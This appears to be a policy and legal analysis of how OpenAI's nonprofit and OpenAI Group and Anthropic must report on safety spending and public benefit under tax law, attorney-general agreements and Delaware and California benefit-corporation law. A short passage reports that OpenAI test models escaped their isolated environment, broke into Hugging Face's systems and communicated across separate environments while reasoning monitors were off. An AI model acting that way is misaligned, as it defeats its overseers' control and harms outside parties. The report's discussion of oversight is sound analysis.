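US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. Private foundations typically get their money from one family or company, and they face stricter rules. The new name, OpenAI Foundation, led some commentators to suspect that OpenAI's nonprofit had become a private foundation.

OpenAI's filing for 2024 shows that it was not a private foundation that year. It used Form 990, whose heading excludes private foundations, which must file Form 990-PF instead. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the organisation still qualifies as a public charity since the restructuring.

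The largest practical difference is that a private foundation must pay out roughly 5% of the value of its investments each year, while a public charity has no minimum. On assets of $167 billion, 5% would be about $8.4 billion, some 200 times what the Foundation granted in 2025. Not For Private Gain makes this comparison in criticising the $1 billion plan, which is less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth. The coalition finds the pace especially odd because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have artificial general intelligence (AGI) inside the company by the end of 2026.

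The Foundation has a partial defence, because nearly all its wealth is in shares with no public market, and it hired its first full-time staff in March, so it could hardly have spent $8 billion well by December. A legal spending minimum would not necessarily have helped safety, since the Foundation could have met it entirely with medical grants.

Readers would learn more about grants from Form 990-PF. A private foundation lists every grant, whatever its size, and names foreign recipients, whereas a public charity's return identifies foreign organisations only by region. A private foundation also lists grants paid separately from those approved for later payment, a distinction missing from the press figures for 2025. Its donors' names are public too, so readers could see how much OpenAI's business had given. But the Group's own safety work would still not appear in the return.

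### What the attorneys general can demand

Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Both therefore had a say in the restructuring, and they agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains 28 numbered paragraphs. Delaware set out its conditions in a Statement of No Objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises eight of them. Those eight do not include the yearly public report, but Not For Private Gain's comparison of the California and Delaware documents places it in paragraph 15 of the Delaware statement. The table below takes its Delaware paragraph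 numbers from that comparison.

| What OpenAI must do | Paragraph (California / Delaware) | Who receives the information | Can the public see it? | Does it mention money, staff or computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the attorney general the contract that sets out the safety committee's approval right | 9 / 7 | Attorney general | Not required | No |
| Share board papers and safety information with the committee's chair | 10 / 8 | Zico Kolter | No | No |
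| Give notice of material changes to the committee's authority | 11 / 9 | Attorney general | Not required | No |
| Provide the Foundation with staff and resources at no charge | 13 / 11 | No report required | The contract is not public | Staff and resources, without amounts; computing power is not named |
| Publish a report on progress towards the mission at least yearly | 17 / 15 | Everyone | Yes | No |
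| Meet officials and keep them informed about operations and the mission | 18 / 16 | Attorney general | Not required | No |
| Give 21 days' notice before agreeing to changes in control or mission | 19 / 17 | Attorney general | Not required | No |
| Reimburse the attorney general's costs in reviewing those changes | 20 / 18 | Attorney general | Not required | Money, but only for the review |

The yearly report offers the best chance of a public figure for safety spending. California's memorandum requires the report from OpenAI Group, which does the safety work, and says it must be "fully public". This is stricter than Delaware's ordinary rule for public benefit corporations, which requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. But the report need only "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The clause doesn't mention safety, specify any contents or require an audit. The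 Group could comply by describing medical discoveries, free access to ChatGPT and its safety tests, without disclosing any safety costs.

OpenAI had not published a report by early September 2026. The memorandum sets no calendar date, but the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was probably due around the end of October 2026.

The meetings could give officials better information. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the Group must be available every quarter. OpenAI must agree on an agenda in advance and provide timely information about its operations. An official could put the safety budget on that agenda and ask how the Group had calculated it. The memorandum does not require either side to make the answer public, and Not For Private Gain found nothing public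 about how often the meetings happen or what they cover.

Paragraph 13 comes closest to dealing with resources. The Group must supply "reasonable services and resources without compensation", including access to its employees, research and models. If the two organisations disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, this right is strong enough for a determined board to obtain a team of engineers for the safety committee, and probably the computing power to run its own tests. No clause requires anyone to report how much the Foundation asks for or receives.

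Another clause may affect how much the Group spends on safety, though it does not reveal the amount. It requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". A natural reading would include the size of the safety budget, which the board would then have to set without regard to profit. If the phrase covers only decisions about releasing particular models, directors can treat the budget as ordinary business.

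### The officials' reasons and the critics' doubts

The attorneys general of Delaware and California mainly wanted to preserve the nonprofit's control over the business, which OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have ended. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wanted the nonprofit to stay in control and get a fair deal, and safety to come before profit. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the terms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that the state had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and to prioritize safety.

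For those aims, a veto over releases is more useful than a budget figure. A company can spend heavily on safety research and still release a dangerous model, so a regulator who wants to prevent that should care most about who can block a release. OpenAI says that under the arrangement, the mission and commercial success "advance together".

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He also said that the company had not resisted. His testimony partly answers critics who doubted that the nonprofit would ever use its powers. One of them, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, called its control "illusory", arguing that there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). It is not clear from the testimony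 which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

More recently, the Not For Private Gain coalition has criticized the Foundation's capacity to oversee the Group. The safety committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them. As of September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board.

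The coalition's concern grew after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents communicating across supposedly separate environments as early as May, but did not understand what it meant. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the safety committee about this before the attack. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed.

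OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved in the incident. A company with a large safety budget could make the same mistake, so the incident doesn't show that OpenAI spent too little on safety. It is still a reason to find out what resources the committee has. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to state in its first yearly report what funding, staff and access to technology the committee receives, with specific numbers that readers can compare from year to year. Those numbers would cover a very small part of OpenAI's safety work, but OpenAI could produce them without first deciding which of its research counts as safety.

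## What Delaware law makes a public benefit corporation report

OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic, PBC are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what they must report about their public benefit. Each must give its stockholders a benefit statement every two years, but the law doesn't require the statement to include any sum of money. OpenAI Group does not appear to have published a benefit statement, and its first is probably due by late October 2027.

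### From the charter to the statement

Delaware added public benefit corporations to its corporation law in August 2013, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Under section 362 of the Delaware Code, such a company's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The law defines this broadly as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Making AI less dangerous and using it to find new medicines would both qualify.

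The benefit statement has to cover whatever benefit the charter names, so the charter's wording affects what a company must report. A company chartered only to prevent AI accidents would have to write about accidents. OpenAI Group's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so its board can choose from many more subjects.

Section 366 lists four things the statement must contain. The table gives two invented examples for an AI developer, and both would probably comply.

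| What the statement must contain | Example without money | Example with money |
|---|---|---|
| The board's objectives | Test every new model for dangerous abilities before release | Increase research on preventing harm |
| The board's standards for measuring progress | Share of new models tested before release | Dollars spent on staff who work only on safety |
| Objective factual information based on those standards | The company tested all nine models | The company spent $120 million over two years |
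| An assessment of the company's success | Objective met | Objective met |

The third item comes closest to requiring a number. A board that has adopted spending as its standard must report facts about spending. But a board that expects an embarrassing figure can adopt a different standard. The section doesn't require the board to set its standards in advance, so the board could choose them after seeing the results. It also doesn't require the board to use the same standards in the next statement, so readers may be unable to compare periods.

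The statement must also cover the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. For an AI developer, these people might include its users, workers whose jobs its products change and people who live near its data centres. The statute lets the board decide who they are and how to measure their interests.

A company can bind itself to do more through its charter or bylaws, which may require it to issue the statement more often than every two years, make the statement public, use a third party's standard, or obtain a third party's certification. A charter requirement would be fairly durable, because changing a charter normally takes a stockholder vote. A company that publishes without such a requirement can stop at any time.

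### California's stricter version

Many other states have based their laws on a model act that requires more reporting than Delaware's law does. California is a useful comparison because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, but they don't have to follow its benefit corporation law. These duties generally depend on where a company incorporated.

Under section 14630 of the California Corporations Code, a California benefit corporation must report every year on how it pursued its public benefit, how much benefit it created, and any circumstances that got in the way. It must also assess its overall social and environmental performance against a third-party standard. Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) quotes the rule that the company must apply this standard consistently across reports or explain why it hasn't. According to a guide by Unit of Impact, the report must also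 disclose any connection between the company and the body that wrote the standard, which would make it harder to use a friendly organisation's standard without readers noticing.

Under section 14621 of the California Corporations Code, the directors must also state whether, in their opinion, the company failed to pursue its public benefit "in all material respects" and, if it did, describe how. A Delaware board must assess the company's success. An honest assessment would include failures, but the board doesn't have to state whether the company failed.

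The company must send the report to its shareholders within 120 days of the end of its financial year and post it on its website. A company with no website should give a free copy to anyone who asks, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2017) advised its clients. The Arizona Legislature's *Preparation of annual benefit report* has similar rules on what goes into the report, including the narrative about what hindered the public benefit.

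Even California's law would not give the public a reliable figure for safety spending. The third-party assessment doesn't need an audit or certification, and the company may leave directors' pay and "any financial or proprietary information" out of the report it posts. A developer could therefore tell its shareholders exactly what it spent on safety and delete the number from the copy on its website. The public would still get a yearly account that the company can't simply withhold, with a stated opinion on whether the company had failed.

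### Suing over the balance between profit and purpose

A stockholder who thinks a PBC spends too little on safety can argue that its directors violated section 365, which requires them to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company. This claim is separate from an objection to the benefit statement, and has its own requirement for bringing it.

Under section 367, stockholders who sue a PBC over the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of its shares on the day they file. If the shares are listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An ordinary Delaware corporation has no minimum holding for derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, according to a textbook on Open Casebook. The version of section 367 published as the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the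 PBC threshold only to derivative suits. Delaware has since extended it to every kind of action over the balancing duty.

Listing greatly lowers the threshold for bringing a case. Anthropic offered its shares at $83 in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Two percent of that would be roughly $30 billion, more than almost any investor could put into one company. The $2 million alternative is about 24,100 shares at the offer price. A pension fund could easily buy that many, and 241 people with 100 shares each could qualify together. The number of shares needed will change with the market price, because the statute uses their value on the day the case begins.

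The 2% rule still applies to OpenAI Group's stockholders. The company filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, according to AP (2026), but hasn't yet listed its shares. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion. If that stake is about 22% of the company, the company is worth around $909 billion, and 2% would be about $18 billion. The Foundation's stake far exceeds 2%, but the Foundation controls the Group's board and shares most of its directors, so it is an unlikely plaintiff.

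Stockholders who meet the threshold would still find it hard to win. Section 365 treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If a board halved its safety research budget after reading a detailed memo on the risks, a stockholder would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest or that no person of sound judgment would have approved the cut. Owning company stock does not by itself count as a conflict under this rule.

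Damages are also unlikely, so a successful plaintiff might get only a court order. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance interests properly does not count as having acted in bad faith or disloyally under two other sections of Delaware law. One lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages, and the other lets it cover their legal costs.

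People outside the company have even less recourse. The directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. OpenAI's purpose refers to all of humanity, but someone who owns no shares can't use section 365 to challenge the safety budget.

OpenAI Group's charter may complicate this a little, because OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires the charter to rule out profit as a consideration on safety and security issues. If that rule covers the safety budget, a stockholder might sue for breach of the charter and argue that the 2% threshold doesn't apply, though it is uncertain how a court would respond.

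### A late, empty or false statement

The ownership threshold in section 367 applies only to suits over the balancing duty, and the section doesn't mention the benefit statement. Section 366 requires the statement but sets no penalty for omitting it. No state office receives or checks the statement.

A stockholder with a single share could probably still ask a Delaware court to order a company to produce an overdue statement, because under the statute the company "shall" provide one. It is less clear what a stockholder could do about a punctual but nearly useless statement. If the statement had some text under each of the four headings, a court would have to decide how much "objective factual information" is enough, with little guidance from the statute.

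California's legislature dealt with missing reports more directly. *CA AB361* created a lawsuit called a "benefit enforcement proceeding" and listed failure to deliver or post the annual report among the grounds for one, so a plaintiff there doesn't have to work out whether the law allows the claim.

Delaware courts can hold directors liable for knowingly misleading their stockholders, and a listed company also has to comply with federal securities law. These rules are easiest to enforce against specific claims, because a vague one such as "strong progress" is hard to prove false. A company that reported $120 million of safety spending when its ledger showed $60 million would risk liability, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the number out.

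### What a stockholder can ask to see

Stockholders can also ask for a company's internal records. Section 220, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, gives this right to any stockholder, regardless of how many shares they own. Someone who owns one Anthropic share through a broker can use it if they provide proof of ownership.

Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in 2025. The act defined which materials a stockholder may demand and set conditions for inspecting them, according to the legislature's summary, which the legal blog Delaware Litigation reproduces. Previously the section had no such list, and courts had more freedom to decide what a company should hand over.

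The stockholder must now make a demand under oath, in good faith and for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a stockholder. Checking whether directors are doing their job would have a good chance of qualifying, but curiosity about AI safety probably wouldn't. The stockholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable precision, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court.

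Several records on the list could help someone looking for a safety budget:

- Everything the company has sent to its stockholders generally in the past three years. This should always include the latest benefit statement, since a company must issue one at least every two years.
- Minutes of meetings of the board and its committees.
- Papers given to the board or a committee in connection with actions it took.
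- Annual financial statements for the past three years.

The board papers are the most promising records. If Anthropic's directors voted on a budget for safety research, the papers behind that vote should be obtainable. If they only heard a presentation about it and took no action, the slides might not be on the list, but the minutes would be.

The list does not include the ledgers and computing records that would show what each team used. To get them, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that those particular records are necessary and essential, which is difficult for someone who hasn't seen them. If a company has no minutes or annual accounts at all, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

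A stockholder who obtains a figure may be unable to publish it, because the company can impose reasonable limits on how the stockholder uses or shares the records. The company can also black out parts that don't relate to the stockholder's stated purpose. Section 220 is therefore much more useful for preparing a lawsuit than for informing the public.

### Is the light rule defensible?

The best argument for Delaware's approach is that public benefit corporations do very different things, and letting each board choose its own measures at least allows it to pick ones that fit. Publicly traded ones include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, as Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. No single list of compulsory measures would suit all of them and a company trying to build AI that surpasses people.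 A general standard for social and environmental performance could easily produce a long report on an AI developer's electricity use and hiring, and almost nothing on whether its models deceive people.

The rule is also cheap to follow. A start-up with ten employees can write its own statement without paying an outside assessor, and a company that wants certification can still buy it. Hanson Bridgett describes the board's power to make the assessment itself as one of the major differences from the model legislation, and regards the optional third-party standard as a nod to best practice. Cost is a weak reason to spare OpenAI or Anthropic an outside assessment, though, because either could easily afford one.

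Critics think the law gives companies too much freedom. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* argues that nobody can hold a company to account without specific, time-bound and quantifiable goals, and that Delaware lets companies neglect their obligations in private. Section 366 does require standards for measuring progress, so the article goes too far in claiming that the law doesn't require measurable standards. But the board writes those standards, and the article is right that nobody independent has to check the results and that the public may never see them.

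How much this matters depends partly on how boards behave when safety and profit conflict. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three settle such conflicts in favour of financial interest, despite their different legal structures. If so, we should expect their boards to choose flattering measures. The conclusion seems a little too sweeping, because the chair of OpenAI's safety committee says that the committee has formally asked for models to be delayed and that the company did not resist.

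Honest directors could also choose badly. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Outside standards would help if good ones existed. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, was more hopeful about listed companies. He expected investors to ask many questions and companies to answer them, partly to win trust. But investors will mostly ask about what affects the share price, and a safety budget may interest them only when it looks too large or something has gone wrong.

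The need for flexibility justifies letting boards choose their measures, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping their statements secret. A company that has already written a statement for its stockholders could remove any trade secrets, as California allows, and post it online at almost no cost.

### When OpenAI Group must report

The statute sets no date for a first benefit statement. If the two years are counted from OpenAI Group's restructuring, which the Delaware Department of Justice cleared on 28 October 2025, the first statement is due by about 28 October 2027. OpenAI could already have sent its stockholders a statement privately, but there is no public sign that it has.

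OpenAI promised California's attorney general that it would publish yearly reports. The first was probably due a year earlier, but none appears to have been public by early December 2026. OpenAI might argue that "at least annually" allows the first report to appear at some point after the first full year, but a long delay would be hard to reconcile with that wording.

California's attorney general is in a stronger position than an ordinary stockholder to act on a missing report, and doesn't need to own 2% of the company to do so. The agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and stays in force unless both sides agree in writing to end it.

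OpenAI could meet both duties with one document if the document covered the four items in Delaware's list and went to stockholders as well as the public. The public would then see which standards the board had adopted and whether any involved money, staff or computing power. If OpenAI keeps the documents separate, it can publish a general account of its progress and show the board's standards only to stockholders.

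## Anthropic's charter, Public Benefit Report and Public Benefit Fund

Until October 2026, the public could read Anthropic's charter purpose and some posts about its governance, but no full account of how well it was serving that purpose. That month, the company published its first Public Benefit Report and announced a Public Benefit Fund, which is to hold at least 5% of Anthropic's shares. The numbers that open the report are mostly about what people have done with Claude, and none measures Anthropic's spending on safety. The Fund could be worth tens of billions of dollars, but because it is a company rather than a charity, it almost certainly won't have to list its grants in a public tax return.

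### The purpose clause and the missing statements

The certificates of incorporation that Stein-Perlman obtained contain two versions of Anthropic's purpose, and Willison quotes both. In 2021 the company's public benefit was to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later certificate up to 2024 replaces that ending with "for the long term benefit of humanity", and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus has almost the same wording.

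The change affects what the board has to report on. The first version referred to three kinds of improvement, and a company could show some of each within a year or two. The second requires the directors to consider the longer term, which suits a company worried about catastrophes, but a benefit that may be decades away is harder to assess in a report on the past two years. Neither version mentions safety, and it would be hard to derive a safety budget from the closest term, "responsibly".

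The charter mainly permits directors to consider more than profit. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, explained this to Ortutay using the sale of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, its directors had to accept even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. A public benefit charter would have let them consider more than the price. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors can spend more on safety than profit alone would justify. The purpose clause doesn't set an amount or require them to disclose what they spend.

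Delaware's two-year rule on benefit statements applied throughout this period. If the two years run from Anthropic's incorporation in 2021, the company had to give its stockholders one statement by 2023 and another by 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because the statements can stay private. The company's web page for its new *Public Benefit Report* mentions no earlier statement.

A stockholder could probably settle part of this by asking to inspect the company's records. That right covers the past three years, which would include a statement from 2025 but not one from early 2023.

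### What the trust can see

By 2023 Anthropic had added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as Anthropic's main innovation on the ordinary benefit corporation. A benefit corporation's directors can weigh its mission against profit, and the trust helps choose Anthropic's directors.

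Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, because good safety research depends on building frontier models (the most capable ones) and commercial success helps pay for them. The argument has some merit, since researchers can't study how the strongest models fail without access to one. But it complicates measuring safety spending, because a company that took it literally could describe nearly its whole budget as a cost of safety research.

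Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the company's safety goals. The public version omits some passages to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, but the trustees, the board and every full-time employee receive the full version. A badly misleading public version would be risky for the company because any of these people might notice and object.

Two goals that Anthropic reports as complete show how hard it is to judge resources from such a document. The company met its goal of launching ambitious research projects by choosing two and starting work on them. It also finished an internal report, on 29 March 2026, about how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. An insider could easily confirm that both goals were met, but a project would count as launched whether it had two researchers or two hundred.

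Anthropic also lets the trust request an outside review of its Risk Report, a separate document on the dangers of its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 edition and urged it to request one next time, at the least.

The trust's influence comes from its power over the board. According to the prospectus, the trust generally elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority. That power is a little weaker than it first appears, because Ortutay describes a board of seven on which the trust directly elects only three. The trust nominates a fourth, who can't join the board or be removed from it without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control. Other stockholders elect the remaining three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those stockholders' votes.

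If the trustees thought Anthropic was neglecting safety, they could therefore replace three directors on their own but would need the committee's help to replace a fourth. Gadinis pointed out to Ortutay that the trust also can't make the directors' everyday decisions. A safety budget is partly the result of many such decisions about staff and chips.

The trustees' backgrounds matter too, because the trust comments on the company's progress in the Public Benefit Report. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, was joining the trust. In July it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. People with this experience can ask directors difficult questions, but they would still need someone to go through the company's records to check a figure for computing power.

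### The first Public Benefit Report

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, wrote the foreword to the company's report, in which she promises more than Delaware law requires. She writes that Anthropic has made significant progress towards its charter, but "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". She says the report will define success, offer "concrete proof" and appear every year, because Anthropic owes the public an honest account of its work, including in areas where success also depends on other people, organisations and governments.

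The main part of the report assesses progress in five areas, which Anthropic calls pillars. For each pillar, the table gives the goals from Anthropic's web page and the number of pages in the report, based on its contents list. The last column is only a rough guide, with examples of costs that might belong under each pillar.

| Pillar | Goal | Pages | Costs that might belong here |
|---|---|---|---|
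| 1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | 3 | Safety researchers and the computing power for their experiments |
| 2. AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, which industry norms sustain and regulation enforces | 3 | Staff who work on safety standards and legislation |
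| 3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace | 2 | Work with democratic governments |
| 4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | AI brings growth, and the prosperity lets everyone pursue a good life | 2 | Biomedical research |
| 5. AI's benefits are shared by everyone | The benefits reach people everywhere, along with the opportunities | 2 | Discounts for nonprofits; research on jobs |

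The pillars' titles are goals, so "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" describes the future Anthropic wants and is not a claim that the company has solved them.

Half of the assessment's 12 pages deal with safety. The number of people, the dollars or the computing power that Anthropic devotes to safety research would most naturally appear under Pillar 1. Someone who counts the cost of promoting safety laws may also need part of Pillar 2, and someone who counts lost jobs as a harm from AI may need part of Pillar 5. The pillars are based on Anthropic's hopes for the world, and there is no particular reason for its accounts to be organized the same way.

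Goals like these also make it hard to judge Anthropic's contribution from the state of the world in a given year. Anthropic could double its safety research and still fail at Pillar 1, because the problems turned out to be too difficult or because another developer released a dangerous model. Democracies could take the lead in AI even if Anthropic did very little for Pillar 3. Figures for the company's own staff and spending would have an advantage here, because Anthropic controls both.

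### What the foreword's numbers measure

A number in a report like this can measure a resource the company puts in, such as money or staff time; an output, which is what the work produces; or an outcome, which is a change in people's lives or in the world. Safety spending is a resource, while Amodei's examples of the benefits of AI are mostly outputs and outcomes.

| Figure in the foreword | What it counts | Kind |
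|---|---|---|
| More than 33,000 | Critical and high-severity flaws that security staff found in widely used software with Claude's help | Output |
| Under an hour, down from as much as a day | Time the World Health Organization's Africa office takes to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak | Outcome for the office's staff |
| 25,000 | Pneumonia cases in a spike that appeared on dashboards made with Claude in Burkina Faso | A fact about patients |
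| 1,762 out of more than 6,000 | Women in prenatal care there who gave birth with a health worker present | A fact about patients |
| 81,000 | Claude users in 159 countries who answered questions about what they wanted from AI | Size of a survey |

The security flaws are most closely related to safety. An attacker with a capable AI model could look for the same flaws, so it helps if defenders find them first. The number of flaws found does not measure the number of attacks prevented, since a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

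The 33,000 flaws would also be a bad basis for estimating a budget. Defenders directed Claude to find them, and some may have been paying customers. Anthropic could have spent a lot if it gave them free computing power, or made a profit if it charged them for the service.

In Burkina Faso, Claude helped aid workers notice that fewer than 30% of the women recorded in prenatal care gave birth with a health worker present. The aid workers are investigating why, and noticing the gap may lead to better care. But the figure measures the problem they found, so it isn't evidence that AI has improved anyone's health yet.

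The outbreak report is a better example of a result, because it compares the time the work takes now with the time it took before. A comparable safety result might be a fall in the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, measured by the same test each year. This would be better evidence of users' safety than a budget, though it would not show whether the fall came from a large research programme or a small change in training.

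The table gives no figures for Anthropic's money, staff or computing power, so it can't support an estimate of the company's safety spending, even under the broadest definition.

### How the report compares with the legal requirements

The report's structure matches the four things Delaware requires in a benefit statement quite well. The five pillars provide the objectives. In the foreword, Amodei says the report defines success, which corresponds to the board's standards, and offers proof, which corresponds to the factual information. The contents list puts the pillars under the heading "Our assessment", which matches the fourth requirement, an assessment.

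Matching the structure of a benefit statement is not enough to make the document one. The law requires objectives and standards that the board has established, so it matters whether the directors adopted the pillars or the company's communications staff drafted them for publication. The law also requires the company to provide the statement to its stockholders. Anthropic put the report on a public website, where any stockholder can read it, but a strict reading might require the company to send it to them.

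These are fairly minor points for the public, which had no legal right to the report it received. The promise of yearly publication is weak because it appears in a foreword, so a later board could drop it unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws contain the same commitment. The second report, presumably due around October 2027, will be the first chance to see whether Anthropic keeps the same measures.

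The report's contents list shows two pages of closing commentary from the trust but no accountant's report, so it is hard to call the report independently checked. The trustees have no financial reason to flatter the company, and they have seen documents that outsiders have not, but they also help choose the board whose progress they are commenting on. Even a critical commentary differs from assurance, in which an accountant tests stated figures against records.

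### Effort, results and sacrifice

Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic's disclosures about its public benefit describe "effort rather than results", and linked to a Los Angeles Times column published two days earlier.

The criticism is partly right about the foreword. A count of software flaws shows that people did a lot of work, but readers have to assume that the work made the public safer. The criticism is a little unfair to the outbreak report, which does describe a modest result.

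The demand for results is hard to meet in technical safety. Anthropic's goal for Pillar 1 is the absence of severe, irreversible harm, and a year without a catastrophe could be due to good research, luck, or models that were not yet capable of causing one. A company can measure some intermediate results, such as how often a model deceives its testers. But it can't show how many disasters it prevented, so any honest report on safety will have to rely partly on evidence of effort.

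Publishing a safety budget would let readers compare effort from year to year, which a list of projects doesn't. It would not answer Chakravorti's complaint, though, because a budget is still a measure of effort.

Chakravorti wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on AI's harms to people other than investors. The statement would have to show, for instance, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. The proposal draws on a register of 103 AI risks, compiled in a research collaboration with the charity Oxfam. Delaware's rule gives the proposal some support, because a benefit statement must also address the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

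But several of Chakravorti's examples fit that rule badly. One is a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and another is a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content, a case that Time reported in connection with OpenAI. Anthropic's conduct did not cause these harms. A statement limited to harms from Anthropic's own products would be more useful for judging its safety work. It would also be harder to write, because the company often can't see what happens after a customer uses Claude's answer.

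Gadinis (2026) made a related argument in a commentary published the same day, *Berkeley Law professor*, writing that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Sarah Kreps of Cornell was more concerned with motive. She told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, and wondered whether American developers would loosen their models' restrictions if Chinese competitors offered models that answer anything.

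Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has already passed this kind of test. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin had published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict its mission, including $500 billion of computing deals and the end of its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with a list of actions that had helped safety at a commercial cost, including supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, filtering dangerous biological requests very strictly, delaying the model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises both lists.

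Mowshowitz agrees that these actions were expensive for Anthropic. But hardly any of them would show up as safety spending. When Anthropic turns away a Chinese customer, it loses revenue, and its accounts don't record the lost sale. Delaying a model has some direct costs, but the largest cost is probably the income lost in the meantime. A developer could therefore make real sacrifices for safety while reporting a small safety budget, and another could report a large budget for work it would have done anyway to please customers.

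Amodei regards the computing deals as ordinary business for a company that thinks it can influence the industry only from a leading position, while Calvin lists them as a reason to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. A figure for safety spending wouldn't settle that disagreement, but it would give both of them something to compare with the $500 billion.

### The Public Benefit Fund

The last item on Amodei's list was a gift of shares. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced it was committing 5% of its shares to the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which would make the 5% worth roughly $75 billion.

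For every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares to the Fund. The announcement's wording can be read in two ways. If the increases compound, the second step comes when the company is worth 2.25 times the baseline. If each increase is half of the original baseline, the second step comes when the value has doubled. The table shows the largest share the Fund could hold under each reading.

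| Company's value compared with the baseline | Largest share if steps compound | Largest share if steps are half the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 3 times | 9% | 13% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

The compounding version seems more likely, because few boards would plan for a fund that might take two-fifths of the company. In either case, only the first 5% is a commitment, and the board has discretion over anything above that.

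Anthropic presents the formula as a way to give the public a larger share of its success. Not For Private Gain's objection to the OpenAI Foundation's warrant also applies here, since directors who care about good causes have one more reason to release a profitable model quickly. The trustees have no financial stake, which is some protection, but they too might care about what the Fund could do with another $50 billion.

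The $75 billion should not be counted as safety spending. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company and created the Fund to pursue the mission in other ways. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct distributions to particular groups of people, and its main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The Fund could give money to outside safety researchers, but Anthropic's description doesn't reserve a share for them.

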